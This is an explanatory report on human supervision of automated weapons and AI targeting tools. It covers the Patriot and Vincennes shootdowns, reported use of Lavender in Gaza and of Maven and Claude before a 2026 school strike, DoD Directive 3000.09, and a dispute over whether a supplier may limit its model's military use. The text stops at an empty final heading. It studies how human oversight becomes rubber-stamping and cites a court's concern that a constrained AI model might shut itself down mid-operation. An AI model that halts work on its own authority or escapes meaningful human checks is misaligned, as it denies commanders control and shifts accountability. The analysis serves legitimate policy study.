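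The kind of error an automated system makes matters as much as how often it errs. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System* describes an experiment in which people searched sonar images for mines, using an automated detector that the researchers could set to produce more or fewer false alarms. People should focus on the images the detector flags if it raises many false alarms but rarely misses a mine, and on the images it passes if it misses mines but rarely raises false alarms. Either detector could be described as "90% accurate", so people could not use that figure to decide which images to check.

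A forced delay gives people time to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a compulsory wait, a design that made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, and one that made them ask to see it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong answers more than explanations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best. A ten-second wait would also use up all the spare time the loitering munition's operator has. Asking him to decide first would be safer for a planned strike than for an attack already under way.

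Planting fake errors can give supervisors more errors to find. Airport scanners do this by adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage. If the program that makes one real error in 1,000 cases also showed one fake error in every 100, a supervisor who checked every case would find an error about every half hour instead of every five and a half hours. Managers could also measure how many errors the supervisor missed, which they can't do reliably when real errors are so rare.

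But about ten in every 11 errors the supervisor found would be planted, and he might start treating real ones as tests. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling the supervisor immediately after each test that the error was planted should limit that damage. The planted errors must also resemble the program's real errors, or he will learn to look for the wrong things, such as school buses labelled as missile launchers.

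## Cases in which supervision of weapons and targeting failed

When a weapon kills the wrong people, investigators have to work out what went wrong, whereas researchers running an experiment know which error they planted. Investigators usually find several causes, some of which have nothing to do with automation. It helps to ask in each case who had the authority to act, how long they had, what they were looking at, and what they did.

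### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky. A person must order each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the computer fires at anything it classifies as an attacking missile unless the crew stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

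The first case involved a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. A Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming towards them. Their equipment sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence without asking anyone, and that they had about one minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

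The computer displayed the wrong symbol because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado beginning its descent happened to fit them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. The board found that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So a minute was probably long enough for the computer to correct its mistake, but the crew's doctrine discouraged waiting. They also believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed reckless.

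The crew were also working apart from their headquarters, which is what the British inquiry means when it describes the battery as operating autonomously. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

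Several of the other causes had little to do with the Patriot's automation. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen. A reply to the Patriot's encrypted signal would have prevented the shot. Nobody had loaded the battery with the simpler codes that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure might have prevented a reply to those as well. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not accounted for the Patriots' locations. US Central Command's own investigation blamed the identification failure and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

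In early April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reported. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the crew were keeping their launchers on standby to avoid another accident. When a false missile track appeared, their headquarters told them to bring the launchers to ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered a shot. If this account is right, the crew could have prevented the launch but didn't know they needed to intervene.

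In the third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the system's radar, believing that it belonged to an enemy missile battery. The computer contributed the false track, but the pilot decided to shoot.

A panel of the Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed all three. It judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles, because the batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending and none did any damage. But the operating protocol was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, and in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. Two aircraft in 41,000 flights is a tiny error rate, but those two made up almost one in five of the objects the Patriots fired at, counting the nine missiles. A crew told only that the system rarely makes mistakes would not know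 that this share could be so high.

The panel's main remedy for the Patriot itself was more operator control. This might well have saved White, whose death, on Scharre's account, came from a shot nobody meant to fire. It is less convincing for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew did decide to fire. With a second approval button, the same isolated people would have been looking at the same wrong symbol. The panel's other proposals seem more useful there: better communication between air-defence systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repair of the identification system. That system had already performed badly in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

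### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code.

The captain, Will Rogers, had the authority to defend his ship, and a person had to authorise the shot. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the aircraft didn't answer radio warnings. When Rogers made his decision, the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet and climbing, but his crew were telling him that it was at about 7,800 feet and descending.

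Fogarty's team thought that stress and a fixed expectation of attack might have led sailors to distort what they read without realising it. The sailors had reason to expect an attack. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had since stressed a captain's duty to protect his ship. Commander David Carlson of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, saw the same aircraft as these sailors that morning and correctly judged that it was no threat, though his ship was not in the gun battle.

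The equipment also contributed. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to read altitude figures off a small screen and compare them over time. The investigators also thought that a sailor had left his equipment set to the range of Bandar Abbas, where the airliner had taken off, and so picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground there. According to some later reconstructions, the system changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who then asked about the old number would have received that aircraft's data.

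Even so, the Vincennes is a strong counterexample to the idea that a human decision is a safeguard in itself. A simple rule against firing at climbing aircraft would have saved Flight 655, though not the Tornado, which was descending. A person is supposed to notice such differences, but the Vincennes's crew, under pressure, believed the climbing airliner was descending.

People can also be wrong when all their sources agree. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have flagged contradictions in the reports, but he still wants a person to decide. His example supports the use of AI to check reports better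 than it supports leaving the decision to a person. When a whole platoon or ship's crew expects an attack, their separate reports of one may reflect little more than that shared expectation.

### Lavender in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers described failures in Gaza that speed can't explain. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to list suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His account rests on interviews with six unnamed officers, who said that the program scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000.

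According to these officers, the military approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. The rest had a loose connection with an armed group or none at all. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in such roles. Officers also said that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that rules in the first weeks allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant.

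The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

In both accounts, a database existed and a person approved each target, but the accounts differ on what the approval involved. A rule requiring independent checks doesn't prove that officers carried them out, and six officers' testimony can't establish how common the 20-second review was. Records of individual decisions could settle the disagreement, but the military has not published them.

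If the officers' figures are right, the check could have caught few of the errors. A 10% error rate in a list of 37,000 means about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is male would remove any women, but nearly all the wrongly listed men would pass.

The shortage of time also appears to have been a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 3,080 hours at five minutes each. Ten officers working eight hours a day could finish the longer review in under six weeks. Officers reviewing a list often have that time, unlike a crew with a missile two miles from its ship. Even if a militant will be at a known address for only an hour, officers can check his identity days beforehand. Five minutes might still not have been enough, because an officer who sees only the data behind the program's score may approve the same mistakes after a longer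 review.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were sending the children home when the explosions came, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

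The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. The building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite pictures that it later had three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told the newspaper that the United States was responsible for the strike. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school a military target.

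The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional step in which the military checks the intelligence behind a target.

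*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list built up over decades, so nobody had to decide within seconds. People would normally have reviewed it again in the day or two before the strike. But reviewers who don't compare new pictures with old ones have little reason to doubt a military label on a building beside a naval base.

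#### What is known about AI's part

The military used AI in the campaign. Its Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports do not show that either Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target.

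Accounts of AI's role in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. By October, a Bloomberg investigation had reported that the Pentagon's investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* included that finding and reported that officials meant to delay the full report.

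The later account probably deserves more weight because the investigators had done much more of their work by then. But it is second-hand, and "too much reliance on AI" could mean several things. Maven may have ranked the school highly because of the old label. Officers may have assumed that the software had checked the label. Or the software may have produced targets so quickly that people stopped looking closely. In each case, a person could have made the original mistake and AI could still have contributed to it going uncorrected.

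Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the imagery or an internet search would have revealed the school. That is plausible if somebody had set up such a check, but an AI program that reads only the faulty database has no advantage over a person reading it. The check would have been quick, since comparing 1,000 targets with a public map at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or roughly one long day for ten analysts.

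The military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, the CIA used old maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people. Lawfare blames a flawed process for selecting targets in the Minab case as well, and argues that the debate about AI misses the main problem. The process and the AI can both matter, because a flawed process produces more strikes when software speeds it up.

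#### Responsibility and the death toll

Some former officials point to decisions higher up. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of a Pentagon office that works on protecting civilians, which stopped it updating "no-strike lists" of places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press about the cuts, but he also said that people already knew the list was out of date. The analyst's note was also years old by then. The cuts didn't create the error, though they may have removed a chance to catch it.

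In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target went beyond negligence. The mission, which is not a court, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly and committed a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report, and President Trump had said in June that he didn't think the United States had carried out the attack.

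The death toll is also uncertain. Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths in the account The New York Times published in March, while state media had settled on 168. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name. Reporters from Drop Site News counted at least 156, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

| Who counted | Dead | Children |
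|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Iranian state media | 168 | No separate figure |
| Airwars | 157 named, and no more than 168 in all | 123 of those named |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 |

The kind of failure is the same whichever count is correct. The Airwars count is the most useful because it is based on individual names, though it could omit people whose families stayed silent. Many bodies were too badly damaged to recognise, Iran shut down the internet on the first day, and families feared punishment for talking to foreign reporters. The Iranian government also turned 168 into a slogan, which the national football team wore on pins at the World Cup.

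The law requires the Pentagon to report on civilian casualties every year, but not to say whether AI contributed, so even a full report might leave that out. At a hearing covered by Military Times, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International asked Congress to require that disclosure.

### Human approval in Ukraine

Ukraine's Avengers program searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. People still confirm each target and decide which ones to use scarce ammunition on. The article raises the question of when that confirmation stops being meaningful because tired staff are approving recommendations they can't properly examine.

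Twelve thousand a week is about 71 an hour, day and night. Checking them for 20 seconds each would take 67 hours a week, which two people could manage, while five minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40 hours a week. Whether approval is a formality depends on how many reviewers Ukraine has and how long a proper check takes, and the article gives neither figure. It also gives little information about mistakes, so it is evidence of a serious risk of rubber-stamping but not of how often it happens.

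Reviewers are probably hard to find. Ukrainian front-line units commonly have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they are meant to have, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. However, a shortage of ammunition gives people a reason to look at targets, because somebody has to choose between them, and an army with unlimited bombs would lose that check.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, told the same congressional hearing that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times. She wants tests of whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure. Such tests could provide the error rates missing from public reporting.

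Ukraine has dropped human approval of each strike for one narrow task, in which its Octopus interceptor drone can find and destroy incoming Russian drones. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevented. This is a good argument if nearly everything in the area is hostile. That would have been true for the Patriots in Iraq during a heavy missile attack, but not with 41,000 friendly flights passing through.

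### Sorting the failures

Ukraine is missing from this table because the reporting identifies a danger and no particular strike that went wrong.

| Case | Too little time | Too many decisions | Wrong data | Misplaced trust | Pressure from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Partly | No | Yes | In the computer's label | Training to fire early |
| F/A-18 | Unclear | No | Yes | In launchers that would wait for an order | An order to make them ready |
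| Vincennes | Yes | Several threats at once | Mostly right, but badly displayed | In shipmates' reports | Emphasis on protecting the ship |
| Lavender, as officers described it | No | Yes | About 10% of names | In the list | Demands for more targets |
| Minab | No | Possibly | Yes | In the database, and reportedly in AI | Staff cuts, disputed as a cause |

Imagining that each supervisor had ten more minutes helps separate these causes. The Tornado would almost certainly have survived. Rogers would probably have noticed that the aircraft was still climbing, or at least that it hadn't attacked. In Minab, the extra time might have been enough, but only with a current picture instead of the old one.

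Wrong data is especially difficult for a final reviewer to catch because it looks like every other entry on the screen. The supervisor's trust looks foolish afterwards, but it was often what the organisation had taught. The Patriot crew followed their training, and the planners of the strike that hit the Chinese embassy relied on an agency responsible for knowing what the target was.

Pressure from above is the hardest of the five to prove. Inquiries can recover radar tracks and the time of a launch, but a superior's impatience is less likely to be recorded. The evidence for it in Gaza and Minab comes largely from unnamed officers and former officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame. It could still explain some of the other failures, since the people who set the pace and staffing determine how many targets each reviewer has to check.

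## What governments and treaty talks require of human judgment

Governments write the rules for the officers and officials who set the pace of targeting. The best-known rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not forbid fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, contrary to a common belief.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

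The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further operator input. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed so that operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

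| Class | Who selects the target | Place of the human | Extra review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | On the loop | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, except for non-lethal means such as jamming equipment |

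Under the Pentagon's definition, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole type of tank. Noah Tan describes a hard case in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the definition leaves unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. If they may, the officer who approved the formation as a target has in effect let the drones decide which vehicles belonged to it.

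The American government requires weapons of every class to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and the right level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A captain who studies the traffic in a strait and then sets the ship's gun to fire by itself for four hours could therefore comply without approving any individual shot.

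Before the 2023 revision, the think tank CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive did not contain the phrase "human in the loop." The revision didn't add it. Yet a Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop. The official may have been describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without amending the directive.

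The directive also sets more specific requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its operators intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request instructions from them. Its display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The armed services must test it in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt, and train its operators in what it can't do. They must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, but they don't have to reduce it to the lowest possible level, which would mean never firing the weapon.

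Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole process for urgent military need, though the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

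### The exemption for fast defence

Operator-supervised weapons don't need the senior review if they select only equipment as targets, not people, and defend an occupied base or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive very fast or in overwhelming numbers. A similar exemption covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

These attacks leave a supervisor the least time. The destroyer's gun would qualify because its crew can stop it. The definition depends on what designers intended operators to be able to do, so the gun is still "operator-supervised" even when the radar first detects a missile at two miles, leaving the crew no time to react.

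The exemption makes sense because navies were using such guns long before 2012, the guns serve a narrow purpose, and sailors may die if their ship has no automatic defence. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and a legal review, and commanders can't move them to other uses without approval. For example, a captain couldn't hunt vehicles ashore with a gun that the Navy had approved for defending ships.

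But before development starts, the senior review also requires the three officials to verify that the design and the plan for using it account for risks to things that are not targets, which matters for defensive weapons too. The Patriot is older than the directive, but it is the kind of weapon the exemption covers, and the two friendly aircraft it shot down in 2003 would presumably have counted as equipment, even though they had airmen inside. The Pentagon could ask the makers of exempt weapons about these risks without delaying anyone in battle, because officials would ask years earlier.

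Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive as a whole inadequate to the ethical, legal and security risks, and found that the 2023 revision did not radically change the 2012 version. American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed any lethal weapon that works without supervision.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

In January 2026, the Pentagon announced in a memorandum that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. Military Times reports that the strategy calls for redesigning military work around current AI. That could give each officer more machine recommendations without any change to Directive 3000.09.

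The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's principles for responsible AI. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials building 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but a weapon can't pass the senior review before fielding unless someone has arranged to monitor it.

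#### The dispute with Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons permits fully autonomous weapons after review, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit on them than American policy sets.

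After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026. The label is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to the Associated Press article *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August, a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

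The appeals court's majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation and cause it to fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and said it might ask the full court to review the decision. The panel delayed its ruling from taking effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

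The dispute was about whether a supplier, as well as the government, may set limits on a weapon's autonomy, and neither court had to decide how much human judgment a weapon requires. A supplier may know better than a general how often its model fails, but a general can't plan an operation around software that someone outside the chain of command might switch off.

#### The targeting doctrine and NSPM-11

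In April, the American military approved a new targeting doctrine that allows for a future shift to systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах*. The stated reasons are that wars are getting faster and rivals are making progress with AI, which may force the United States to use fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said current tools do not choose and attack targets by themselves. Life.ru, a Russian news site, calls Hegseth the army minister in the same report, so its details deserve some caution. If the report is right, the doctrine prepares officers to move from being in the loop to being on it. A new weapon that worked this way would still need the senior review unless it was exempt.

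On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which adopts Hegseth's position on suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or secretly make important changes to it. AI systems must also be "controllable", which means people can monitor how they work and take corrective action as needed. The memorandum doesn't specify when correction must be possible, so the definition seems to cover repairing a program after a bad strike as well as stopping the strike.

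The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, there was no credible public report that the Pentagon had issued the new version. After the deadline, Military Times was still citing the 2023 directive as the policy on human judgment. The Pentagon may have finished a version without announcing it. By law, it must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but notifying the committees doesn't make the new version public.

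The Pentagon is setting up the organisation that will use these weapons before the rules are settled. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want to choose a commander by 7 January and have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027.

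Congress could write a standard of human judgment into the 2027 defence authorization bill, but had not settled the final text as of October. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Senate committee's version would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. The provision covers who buys and tests the weapons but does not set how much a person must decide, and it was uncertain whether the final bill would include it.

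### Three standards for human involvement

Outside the United States, the debate has centred on "meaningful human control". Article 36, the British group that popularised the phrase, said in 2016 that such control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, timely human judgment and action with the possibility of intervening, and someone who is accountable.

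The Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons has used a compromise phrase in its drafts, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". In 2023, the group also advised states, where necessary, to limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to train the people who use it.

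| | Appropriate human judgment | Meaningful human control | Context-appropriate judgment and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum, but the weapon must finish within the period its operators intended | Enough for a person to judge and step in | Depends on the situation |
| Information | Training, a clear display and feedback on the system's status | Accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings | Depends on the situation |
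| Power to stop | Clear procedures for switching functions off, but no general right to veto each attack | A person can step in while it still matters | Depends on the situation |
| Who backs it | The United States | Stop Killer Robots and other campaigners | Negotiators looking for wording that both sides can accept |
| Main objection | "Appropriate" can justify almost any arrangement | The phrase is also vague, and may rule out useful defences | Each state can judge its own situation generously |

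All three standards would probably allow the destroyer's gun to fire by itself when the radar picks up a missile at eight miles, because the crew have time to stop the gun. At two miles they don't, but the captain's careful decision beforehand can still count as appropriate judgment. The gun would not meet Article 36's standard of meaningful control at that distance unless the limits the captain set in advance count as control.

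But most campaigners don't seem to want to ban such guns. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people. The destroyer's gun is fairly predictable, even when the crew can't intervene.

Tan considers meaningful human control as ambiguous as the American standard. That seems a little unfair to Article 36's version, which lists things an inspector could look for. But it specifies no number of seconds or error rate, so an inspector and a navy could look at the same gun and disagree about whether its crew had enough time. Hepworth and colleagues prefer meaningful human command, which avoids having to specify a time but relies on the machine to interpret its orders correctly.

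### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The general law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, and the parties have been discussing a set of rules specific to them for more than a decade.

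In September 2026, the expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The lack of a common definition had been one of the main obstacles to progress. The group also agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left the instrument's legal status open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

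The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and two other organisations had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Delegates agreed to a weaker mandate on 21 November, after arguing overnight about a few words. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

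The conference did not agree to negotiate a legally binding treaty. About 100 countries had asked for binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Diplomats said that Russia's procedural objections had already caused some formal sessions to be cancelled. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks, and counts Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine already uses an interceptor drone that attacks without approval, so it evidently thinks that binding rules could leave room for such defences.

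The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee's resolution in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Only about 100 states wanted binding rules. The resolution probably drew many more because an "instrument" can also be non-binding.

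The mandate could still lead to a binding protocol, but the countries that opposed one in November will have the same power to block it in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia have never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatize them, but it wouldn't bind the armies most likely to use them.

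### Counting targeting software as a weapon

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. It covers those that point out possible targets to their operators, but it may not cover a separate headquarters program, such as the targeting aid that gives an officer a shortlist of 20 vehicles.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose to close this gap by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands drones or other munitions. They argue that this follows from the directive's existing test, which depends on what selects the target, not on what the system is made of. If software chooses a truck and sends a drone to destroy it, reviewing only the drone would miss the software that made the decision.

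The change would do less for tools whose recommendations a person approves. An officer who confirms each target uses something closer to a semi-autonomous weapon, which doesn't need the senior review. But the software would still need realistic tests, trained users and a clear display. Testers could give it an outdated database entry, like the one for the school in Minab, and see whether anyone noticed.

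Bondar and Mande also want the directive to cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to death or destruction. Taken literally, that might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers, and officials who had to review so many systems would probably review them poorly. The two want the United States to catch up with Ukraine and Russia, not to slow its military down, though their evidence on Russia is uneven. They write that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on a drone, and later that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems.

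Tan would make smaller changes but raises the same problem. He notes that it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that plan operations and propose them to commanders.

Anna Mysyshyn testified at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control, and that the person pressing it often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system. The hearing opened with an example of someone who had enough of all three. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A program that reported two men firing a machine gun would have been accurate, but an officer who saw only that report might well have approved an attack.

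Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that policymakers should consider not only a system's degree of autonomy but also how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. A small change in the input can greatly change a statistical AI system's answer, so an officer who has seen the system handle one truck correctly can't assume it will handle a similar truck correctly.

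Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wants the Pentagon to review its strikes afterwards and record whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets. Those records could show how often officers approve a wrong target. But in May the Pentagon's inspector general reported that funding had ended for a platform that managed civilian harm data, and that the senior committee overseeing the work had stopped meeting.

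## Controls that do not depend on a person reviewing each decision

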